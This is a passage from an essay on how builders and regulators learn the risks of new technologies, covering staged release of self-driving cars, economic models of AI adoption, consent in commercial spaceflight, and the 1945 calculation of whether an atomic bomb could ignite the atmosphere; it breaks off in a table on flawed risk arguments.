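After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next design still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new design is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Builders can make that assumption more plausible by changing only a few parts at a time, but strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. For software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure similarity. They could not say whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one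 that controls it throughout the flight.

### Staged release

Builders can also release a technology to the public in small numbers or under easy conditions, watch what happens, and expand only if the results are good. Suppose a company's cars have driven one million miles without seriously injuring anyone. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries per million miles. At that rate, driving another million miles would seriously injure about three people, but expanding at once to 100 million miles could injure 300 before the year's figures are complete. Expanding in small steps lets the company discover a high rate while few people are exposed.

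Waymo has expanded city by city, starting on ordinary streets and adding freeways later. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data included no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so in that city, at least, the company acted before the problem caused a crash.

A staged release assumes that the early stage resembles the later ones. Millions of miles driven on slow city streets reveal little about merging into fast traffic. Each stage must also last long enough for problems to show up. A year of sales to a few thousand patients would not have revealed a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, and a small fleet of new jets could not have shown what happens to a fuselage after 89,000 flights.

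Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars have driven. American companies must report crashes involving their automated cars, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that automated and human drivers have, which does not require mileage but cannot show which drivers crash more often. A regulator that wants to use staged release as a test would need to require mileage reports before allowing each expansion.

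### What builders can measure before public use

The table applies the rule of three to 100 machines running day and night without a failure.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

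Builders can measure moderate risks before public use. French pilots in 1911 had about one death for every 1,150 hours of flying. A manufacturer could have shown that its aircraft were safer than that with about 3,500 hours of test flights without a death, although its test pilots would have borne the risk. It is reasonable to require such testing at that level of risk, and a company that skips it is choosing to let customers discover the faults through use.

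Designers can also arrange a system so that no single part needs a failure rate too low to measure. Under 1991 draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors, nobody should assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 emergencies. Engineers can check a claim of this rate with 30,000 simulated emergencies, if the simulations are realistic. A plant that needs more protection must add a separate system, and its builders must then argue that the two will not fail together.

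For very small risks, builders have to rely on such arguments or wait for evidence from service, which can also take a long time. Between 2021 and 2025, the world's airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. To show that a new model was at least that safe, airlines would have to fly it about 17 million times without a fatal accident. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need 23 years to do this, and by then many of the first aircraft would be close to retirement.

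## When a bounded risk is acceptable: the cost of waiting and consent

Builders who have tested a machine as far as they reasonably can still have to decide whether to release it while some of its dangers are unknown. If they wait, they may find those dangers, but people go without the machine in the meantime, and some may die for lack of it. Even when the possible harm is bounded, the right choice depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk and on who would suffer from each choice.

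### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky wrote his letter defending trial and error in April 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and he wanted to explain why the accident had not changed his mind. He argued that people learn by making errors, so a rule that forbids errors prevents learning, and that someone who must know how everything will turn out "can't do anything new at all".

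Part of his argument is that foresight is limited. The possible harms of a technology vastly outnumber the harms it actually does, and ruling them out one by one is extremely expensive. He quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who thought research was often a less reliable guide than experience and called the world "the largest laboratory".

Wildavsky also thought that people learn from small errors how to avoid large ones. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and its pioneers suffer the consequences. If fewer people try it, they make fewer mistakes for others to learn from, and more faults stay in the design. The history of accidents supports this only in part. Near misses came before both the 1974 crash near Dulles and the accident at Three Mile Island, but the warnings did not reach those who needed them.

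He also counted the loss of benefits during a delay as a danger. Expensive energy, for example, harms poor people's health as well as their incomes. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, he later argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, summarises his view that richer people are safer because they can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. He concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills.

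This is a sensible minimum, but it is hard to apply. Officials can count the people who die in boiler explosions, but they would have to estimate how many die because the cost of inspections slightly lowers the incomes of millions of people.

Wildavsky attributed to David Pearce the criterion that makers should solve a technology's problems before introducing it. This has some appeal, because a regulator finds it harder to refuse a technology after a company has spent heavily on it, as the Fermi 1 reactor showed. The criterion would also have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide. But makers often discover the problems only through use. De Havilland believed it had dealt with metal fatigue in the Comet, so it could have met Pearce's criterion in good faith and still lost both aircraft.

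Wildavsky preferred to anticipate harms that are predictable, which would include a boiler bursting from too much pressure. He also agreed, in *Searching for Safety*, that a society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. These exceptions to trial and error are less helpful when a harm would be enormous but nobody can predict it with any confidence.

He also objected to adding a margin of caution at the end of a risk assessment, because an assessor who has weighed each harm by its probability has already accounted for the danger, and adding a margin counts it twice. That is true if the probabilities are right. But if the assessor has probably set one of them too low, as Boeing did with MCAS, a margin helps correct the mistake.

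### How long is it worth waiting?

Weighing harms by their probability also gives a simple way to decide when to release a technology. Suppose that using it is worth 1 unit a year, but that it might cause a single disaster at the moment of release, with a loss of 1,000 units. The chance of disaster is now 1 per cent, and each year of research halves it. Releasing the technology today therefore has an expected loss of 10 units.

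| Years of waiting | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Benefit forgone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.625 | 4 | 4.625 |

The first year of waiting saves 5 units and loses 1, the value of a year of use. The second saves 2.5 and the third 1.25, so they are worthwhile too. A fourth would save only 0.625, less than the 1 unit lost, so the developers should release the technology after three years.

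In general, if research removes a fraction r of the risk each year, another year of waiting pays when

r × p × D > b,

where p is the current chance of disaster, D is its cost and b is the value of a year's use. A disaster a thousand times worse would justify only ten more years of waiting, because ten halvings reduce the risk about a thousandfold. The speed of research can matter more. If a year's work removed only a twentieth of the risk, the first year would save 0.5 units and cost 1. The developers should then release the technology at once, provided that people will use it for long enough to repay the expected loss of 10.

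Regulators rarely know these numbers, but the calculation still shows that they should ask whether anyone will use a proposed delay to learn more about the risk. While recombinant DNA research was restricted, biologists learned more about its risk by testing K-12 bacteria in volunteers and mice. Without those tests, the same delay would have done just as much harm and left the risk as uncertain as before.

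### When only use reduces the risk

Now suppose that the developers can learn nothing from research and can discover the fault only through use. The chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent however long they wait, and each year of waiting adds another unit of loss. Since waiting has no benefit, the choice is between full release, abandonment and a small trial.

A year's trial at one-hundredth of full scale would forgo 0.99 units of benefit. If harm shrinks in proportion to scale, a disaster during the trial would cost 10 units instead of 1,000. Suppose that a fault, if there is one, has a chance q of showing itself in the trial, and that the developers can then fix it cheaply. The trial reduces the expected loss from release by 10q and adds an expected loss of 0.1q from the trial itself. It pays if

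10q − 0.1q > 0.99,

or q > 0.1. The developers should run the trial if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of exposing the fault.

This result holds only if a small trial keeps the damage small. If one faulty copy could do the full 1,000 units of damage, as an organism that escaped and spread might, the trial would have the same chance of disaster as a full release and would delay the benefits. Small trials are therefore most useful for harms that each machine causes separately, such as a burst tank or a car crash.

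### Releasing self-driving cars early

Self-driving cars can improve through use, and they would replace human drivers, who already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing the cars on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

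Their model assumes that the cars learn from driving, so putting more of them on the road makes them safer sooner. It also makes assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how much more people travel and whether ordinary cars get safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
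| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035. People trust cars released later more and adopt them faster, but this never makes up for the 20 lost years. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios, and waiting did not save lives in the long term in any of them.

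This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but the model assumes much of what a regulator would need to find out. In the model, the cars are already safer than human drivers on the day of release. A regulator could not confirm this before release by counting deaths in test driving, because the test would take billions of miles. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

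She also warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and she thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than humans and nearly perfect. Her husband co-founded Nuro, which was developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which outside reviewers had checked.

### Learning from research or from use

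Economists have built similar models for new technologies that might spread through the whole economy, with artificial intelligence as their main example. They disagree about how fast to proceed, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns simply by waiting. The technology either will or will not lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, however many industries use the technology. Every year without one is therefore good news. After t years the probability that a disaster is still to come falls from μ₀ to

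μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt)).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, the initial probability that the technology will cause a disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8 per cent, and 40 reduce it to about 3 per cent. When a disaster strikes, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Acemoglu and Lensman found that the industries where the technology could do the least damage should adopt it first and the most dangerous last, with adoption speeding up as confidence grows.

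They compared two new technologies, one growing 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology and the other 1.8 points faster. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one. Under their adoption rule, the faster technology would start spreading after about 9 years instead of 18. But they assumed that its potential damage grows with its abilities, so the most exposed industries should wait longer. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

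The 60-year figure is sensitive to the assumed growth and discount rates. In that example, the technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year and the model discounts the future by 4 per cent, so distant losses hardly shrink when converted to present value. Permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of 500 units, compared with about 71 at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

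*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces the assumption that people learn about harms by waiting with the assumption that they learn through use. In its two-period model, people are more likely to discover in the first period that a technology is harmful if more of them use it, and they learn nothing if nobody does.

Suppose that a technology can be used for two periods that count equally. Use brings 1 unit of benefit in each period, and a harmful technology also does 5 units of damage in each. If the regulator cannot learn anything from the first period, it should allow the technology only when the probability of harm is below 20 per cent. If full use would reveal the harm and people could then stop, the limit rises to 33 per cent. When the probability is between these limits, the regulator accepts an average loss in the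 first period to make a better decision in the second.

If people could not stop, the regulator should be more careful. With the same numbers, full release is best only when the probability of harm is below about 11 per cent. At 20 per cent the regulator should release the technology at half scale, and above 23 per cent it should not release the technology at all. The table shows how learning changes the best amount of early use in Gans's model, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a regulator who would have allowed the technology anyway.

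| How people learn | If they can stop using it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More early use | Less for an optimist, more for some pessimists |
| From research | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans focused on harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he distinguished from catastrophic risks. He thought laboratory research works well for drugs and many physical products, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour.

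Past cases do not all support the same assumption about how people learn a technology's risks. Research answered many of the questions about recombinant DNA, but only use could show how rarely jets crashed. Doctors needed both use and time to discover the cancers that X-rays caused. Recruiting many more operators in 1896 would have harmed more people without producing most of the evidence much sooner. It would have been better to expose a few operators and follow them for two decades, though no one then knew to do that.

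In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) put both kinds of learning into one model. A company decides how far to expand a technology in each period and can't reverse the expansion. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, and it may know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that the regulator revises as evidence arrives.

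The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose given what it knows. If the company goes more slowly, it probably wants to be able to stop if bad news arrives. The company is more eager for the technology than society is, so society would want it to avoid any risk that makes it hesitate. There is also a proof that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

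Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. For self-driving cars, a limit on the pace of deployment is easier to picture. A regulator would set the maximum number of cars and raise it as the crash figures came in. Waymo has expanded from city to city, but mostly at a pace it chooses itself. The regulator would still need to know roughly how much harm the cars might do, and a company that controlled the mileage data could make that difficult.

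### Who is exposed

All these models add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A death counts the same whether the person chose the danger or just lived under the flight path. Many people think this difference matters, and may accept a risk to a test pilot that they would not accept for someone on the ground.

Many of the first pilots died, but most had chosen the danger. Lilienthal and the Wrights understood their gliders better than anyone else and stood to get much of the credit if they succeeded. The mail pilots had less control over the risk, because the Post Office chose the aircraft and the timetable. But they knew that colleagues were dying, and they could resign.

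Passengers also choose to fly, but they cannot inspect the aircraft, so they rely on the manufacturer and the regulator to tell them about unusual dangers. The people who boarded the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019 did not know how many more crashes FAA analysts thought possible without a fix. They had agreed to the ordinary risk of flying, which was far smaller.

Bystanders, such as the people hit by early aeroplanes, may not have agreed to the risk. McCullough and his colleagues recognised that people who live near a reactor are in a similar position. Bystanders can sometimes move away or object at a public hearing, but both take effort, and having these options does not amount to consent.

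People not yet born cannot object to a risk. The children whom thalidomide injured had no say in their mothers' treatment, and rice farmers had no say in the earlier spraying that left arsenic in their soil. A government can try to represent later generations, but its officials must guess what those people would accept.

Even willing and competent adults can give informed consent only to risks that someone can tell them about. The first X-ray operators could not have knowingly accepted the risk of cancer, because no doctor knew about it. At most, they could have agreed to use a machine whose long-term effects were unknown, which is close to agreeing to take part in an experiment.

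### Engineering as a social experiment

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger developed this comparison in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. Engineers never know everything about a new product when they release it. They learn the rest by watching what happens to its users, much as medical researchers learn from patients in a trial. But engineers usually have no control group, and they do not select the people the product will affect.

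Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe the public some of what researchers owe their patients, including information and a chance to refuse. This standard works for a product that affects only its buyer. It is much harder to apply to a railway or a power station, because if everyone nearby had to consent, one person could stop the project for everyone else.

Ibo van de Poel asks for something weaker than individual consent. He gives 16 conditions, grouped under four principles, for an acceptable experiment with a new technology.

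| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. People monitor the effects, and can and will change or stop the experiment. They contain the hazards as far as is reasonable, expand deliberately, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and do not weaken society's resilience. |
| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and everyone's responsibilities are clear. |
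| Respecting choice | The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. The hazards and benefits are fairly shared. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, those responsible pay compensation. |

Approval by a legislature replaces the individual veto, but a majority can vote to put a minority at risk. The conditions on justice and withdrawal guard against this. People still have to judge what to do when a technology meets some conditions but not others, as with American commercial spaceflight.

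### Commercial spaceflight in the United States

In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from making most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. The ban, called the "learning period", was supposed to last eight years and give companies time to improve their vehicles without burdensome rules. Congress has extended it several times. The latest extension, in December 2024, moved the end date from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The FAA's *Human Space Flight* still gave the 2028 date in June 2026.

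The ban has exceptions. The FAA sets medical and training requirements, and it can regulate a design or practice that has caused a serious injury, a death or a dangerous near miss. It also licenses launches and re-entries to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. American law therefore protects bystanders in advance, but relies mainly on informed consent to protect the people on board.

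Before a launch, the company must tell its passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and give the safety record of its own vehicle and of every other launch or re-entry vehicle that has carried people. It must also give passengers a chance to ask questions, and the FAA checks all this before the flight. The company must also have shown in a test flight that the vehicle works as intended.

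Spaceflight does well on van de Poel's conditions about choice. Passengers are adults who know they are taking a serious risk and can withdraw until shortly before launch. Congress has repeatedly voted for the arrangement. The hazards also fall mainly on people who want to fly, and companies have expanded slowly, with 51 missions by May 2025.

The US approach to commercial human spaceflight does less well on compensation. Passengers must waive their claims against the company, its contractors and the government, so a family might receive nothing from them after a death. Employees are also in a weaker position than customers who fly for pleasure, because their jobs depend on accepting the risk. In 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. That was the only death on these missions by May 2025. The FAA could have made new rules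 after the crash but did not, and the official investigators had not recommended any.

The condition that there is no other reasonable way to learn is harder to judge. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* argues that analysis provides comfort but not real safety, and that companies will learn more by making tens, then hundreds, then thousands of flights. The advocacy group compares the learning period with the early, unregulated years of commercial aviation, when builders improved their machines rapidly. It wants regulators to forbid practices that have proved unsafe rather than ones they only imagine are unsafe.

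Early aviation gives this argument only partial support. French pilots flew 30,000 hours in 1911, while American companies made 51 crewed spaceflights in about two decades. One of the 36 suborbital flights failed catastrophically, and none of the 15 orbital flights did. By the rule of three, 15 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of one in five. There have been too few flights to measure the chance of losing a crew, so NASA requires companies carrying its astronauts to show by calculation that it is no more than one in 270.

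The early years of flying also showed how slowly lessons can spread without a regulator. Even after two pilots had died in similar failures, Blériot's company took two years to modify its wings. Space companies may have a similar problem. A 2023 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that they might not share information about mishaps for fear of helping competitors. A company that keeps a near miss secret leaves other companies' passengers exposed to a danger it already understands.

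By 2023 the FAA thought that it and the industry were ready to move towards regulation, but major industry groups wanted more time. After two decades, the case for a complete ban on new rules on occupant safety seems weak. Congress could let the FAA require companies to report mishaps without letting it dictate how they build spacecraft. Even if the ban ends on schedule, passengers will not have new protections immediately, because the FAA cannot propose them until then. The FAA had estimated that a final rule would take about five years from April 2023, when it began consulting industry.

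### People harmed by delay did not consent either

Critics of caution reply that delay also harms people without their consent. They include patients who die while officials review a heart drug and pedestrians killed by drunk drivers while self-driving cars are kept off the road. Wildavsky argued more generally in 1979 that avoiding risk "implies choice just as much as assuming it".

He was right that a regulator who says no must justify that decision too. But many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. On this view, a company that releases a dangerous car is responsible for the pedestrian it hits in a way that the regulator is not responsible for the drunk driver's victim. People who judge policies only by their results reject that distinction and compare the number of deaths.

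The distinction matters less when the same person faces both dangers. A dying patient who wants an unproven drug accepts its risk, and a regulator who forbids the drug stops her from trying to save herself. She may still need protection from a seller who exaggerates the drug's chances, but nobody can defend the ban as protecting her from a risk she never accepted.

Road users face both dangers too. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had done all the driving and been 10 per cent safer, about 3,700 fewer people would have died. Some of the 33,300 people who still died would have survived with human drivers. Nobody could have known beforehand who they would be, so each road user could have welcomed the change because it improved their own chances of survival. This argument fails if the benefit is uneven. If the cars protected their occupants but hit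 more cyclists, cyclists would be in more danger so that other people could be safer.

Delaying space tourism would cause hardly any deaths, so the harm from waiting gives little reason to hurry. The better argument for allowing it is that adults should be free to risk their own lives. That argument does not apply to a power station or a pesticide, because their makers cannot limit the risk to people who choose it.

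Both delay and haste can harm later generations. Wildavsky thought the best way to treat them fairly was to leave them richer and more capable, so that they could deal with problems nobody had foreseen. Wealth and knowledge would help them clean arsenic from a field or replace a faulty aircraft, but would be of little use against a harm that left nobody able to correct it.

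## Technologies whose first failure could not be corrected

After the two Comet crashes of 1954, investigators could still look for the fault, and passengers could fly in older aircraft in the meantime. People could not learn from a failure so large that it left them unable to investigate or return to older technology. Builders who think a technology might fail in that way have to find out about the danger without letting the failure happen.

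### Four obstacles to trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse give four reasons why trial and error can be a poor way to control a hazard. A trial may affect a very wide area, sometimes the whole planet, so that one mistake puts billions of people at risk. The harm may be irreversible, as when a species dies out or waste poisons groundwater that takes centuries to renew. Evidence of harm may appear only after much of the damage has happened. There may also be too many hazards to monitor. In the 1980s, American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, but toxicologists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them for causing cancer.

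These obstacles do not always rule out trial and error. Regulators eventually acted on DDT, for example, despite the long wait for evidence. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error works well only when people can bear the effects of a mistake and get clear evidence of it fairly soon. Airliner crashes meet both conditions. The cancers of early X-ray operators met only the first, because they took decades to appear. A meltdown in a large reactor with no effective containment would be evident quickly, but people could not bear its effects.

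Damage to the ozone layer, which filters ultraviolet light from the sun, meets neither condition. In 1974 two scientists warned that fluorocarbons, the gases used in aerosol sprays, might destroy enough ozone to cause millions of cases of skin cancer. Their warning rested on a theory of how the gases would behave. They had no patients as evidence, and nobody could run a realistic test on the atmosphere. The United States banned most fluorocarbon sprays anyway, since people could easily do without them, but let manufacturers keep using the gases in refrigerators. Few other countries followed. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote, the world was releasing as much ozone-destroying material as it had at the height of the controversy, and governments had only just agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to cut production together.

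### Limiting the damage first

Morone and Woodhouse found five strategies in the way Americans had dealt with such hazards.

| Strategy | What regulators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Prevent the worst outcome or limit its damage | Banning fluorocarbon sprays |
| Caution | Assume the worst while the danger is uncertain | A law against adding any substance that causes cancer to food |
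| Advance testing | Study the hazard under controlled conditions | Draining the coolant from a small reactor in Idaho in 1985 to see what it released |
| Priorities | Study the gravest or most widespread hazards first | Choosing chemicals by production volume, exposure and similarity to known causes of cancer |
| Learning from error | Watch for mishaps and correct their causes | Auditing testing laboratories after some had produced fraudulent results |

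Regulators should begin with protection and caution, then use tests and experience to learn how bad the hazard is. They can then tighten or relax the original precautions. Morone and Woodhouse thought people could avoid error almost completely only in a few activities, such as air traffic control, where those involved have nearly all the information they need. Elsewhere, regulators should expect mistakes and keep them from becoming disasters.

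Their system therefore still uses trial and error, but regulators have to make it safe first. If a mistake could be severe, they should limit the possible damage in advance. If evidence will come too late, they can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, worked on several methods of enriching uranium in parallel because it could not wait to see whether one worked before starting on another.

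Caution is hard to apply in practice. The law on food additives made no exception for tiny amounts, but chemists became able to detect traces of suspect substances in almost any food. Regulators rarely enforced the law. It may also be impossible to limit the damage from a failure. In that case, the most important question is whether people can learn anything useful from failures smaller than the one they fear.

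### Do existential risks rule out smaller trials?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the best-known argument against relying on trial and error for the worst dangers. It defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom separates these risks from disasters that people can recover from, including the Chernobyl accident and both world wars. People learned to cope with wars, epidemics and industrial accidents because these happened many times. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Bostrom concludes that people must foresee existential risks and act against them before the first disaster.

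This is true of the final disaster, but people can still learn from the trials that come before it. Biologists, for example, tested their fears about recombinant bacteria inside a maximum-security laboratory. Bostrom himself suggests similar precautions for microscopic machines that copy themselves, which do not yet exist. Builders could keep them in sealed environments or make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

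A small-scale trial is useful only if the damage stays small and the small system would fail for the same reasons as the large one. Small reactors do not always meet the second condition. Engineers could have run them safely for decades without learning that a larger core might melt through its containment building.

Bostrom's argument does not show which technologies allow useful small trials. Builders have to work that out for each technology, and they may get it wrong. If they run a trial that they wrongly believe is small, they risk the kind of failure he warns about, one that cannot be corrected.

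### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created. The Manhattan Project carried out the test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Three years earlier, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

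Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, travelled to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, was much less worried. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

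Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the reasoning in a secret 1946 report. Their argument before the Trinity test may have differed, but the report shows how physicists at the laboratory approached the problem.

They began with what happens when two nitrogen nuclei fuse. The most energetic result is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, with a release of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit that physicists use for the energy of single particles. These fragments heat the nuclei around them, which pass some of the energy on to electrons. As the fast electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays. The X-rays escape through the air and take their energy with them. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the X-rays cool it. The physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

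safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

If this number is above 1, the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the reaction can spread.

In 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and, in one version of the calculation, that any two nitrogen nuclei that met would fuse. In reality both nuclei are positively charged, so at lower speeds they usually repel each other before they can touch.

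Even with these assumptions, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature the physicists considered, but it fell as the air got hotter. They called this decline "the only disquieting feature" and gave the lowest value as about 1.6, in a passage reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

That margin applied only at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, because fragments would escape a small volume before giving up much of their energy. The physicists considered a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating it would take the energy from the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. If the reaction did start to spread, it would also lose energy to X-rays,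 which would pick up energy from electrons as they crossed the larger hot region and carry it away.

The safety factor measures how wrong physicists could be about the rates without changing the conclusion, not the probability of ignition. With a factor of 1.6, fusion could produce energy 50% faster than they assumed and the reaction would still die out. The factor does not account for processes they left out. Teller and his colleagues recognised this and wrote that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

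Outsiders also worried about a chain reaction in air or water. In March 1946, as the US Navy prepared to explode a bomb under water, Bethe (1946) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this concern was justified and deserved a detailed examination. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that month. He thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory, and he therefore found arguments for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

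Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the missing measurements in the 1950s, using a new accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the results mattered. Wiescher and Langanke explain that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, and that a nuclear explosion heats the air only to a few million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at a dangerous rate. In 1979 physicists at another American weapons laboratory calculated that no explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

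The accelerator provided the kind of small trial that Bostrom's argument allows for, testing the most doubtful step in the calculation without an explosion. But this test came years after Trinity, so in 1945 the bomb's builders had to rely on theory and on assumptions they hoped were pessimistic enough.

Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk, although the disaster was physically impossible. He argues that people can act only on what they know, so a danger they cannot rule out is a risk for them. On this view, the risk the builders took depends on how much confidence their evidence justified. Bethe thought it justified almost complete confidence. He was right about the atmosphere, but that does not show that Compton and Oppenheimer were wrong to want experiments.

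### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. Physicists at Los Alamos had left an important process out of a calculation, and the designers predicted an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT. The actual explosion was equal to 15 million tons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

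The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but assumed lithium-7 would hardly react. In the explosion, lithium-7 broke up and produced tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a model that failed although the underlying theory was sound. The designers understood nuclear reactions well in general but misjudged which ones mattered in this bomb.

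The Castle Bravo explosion was roughly two to four times as powerful as predicted. An error that large in the rate of nitrogen fusion would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 in the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But that calculation was less open to error, because Teller and his colleagues were trying to set an upper limit, while the Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so the true figure could easily be higher. The factor of 1.6 also applied only at a temperature that no bomb has come near.

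More worryingly, the 1945 calculation and the Castle Bravo design were both the work of experts in a mature science who knew that a mistake could kill. The 1945 group got the answer right, but the Castle Bravo designers left out a reaction that supplied much of the explosion's energy. After the test, they could correct their model and use it for the next bomb. If a similar omission in the 1945 calculation had hidden a real danger, nobody would have survived to correct it.

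### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for taking such mistakes into account. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they assume that their own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

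Suppose that one in 1,000 arguments of this quality is seriously flawed, and that if this argument is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000.

| | Chance of disaster | Chance of this case | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 1 in a billion | 999 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion |
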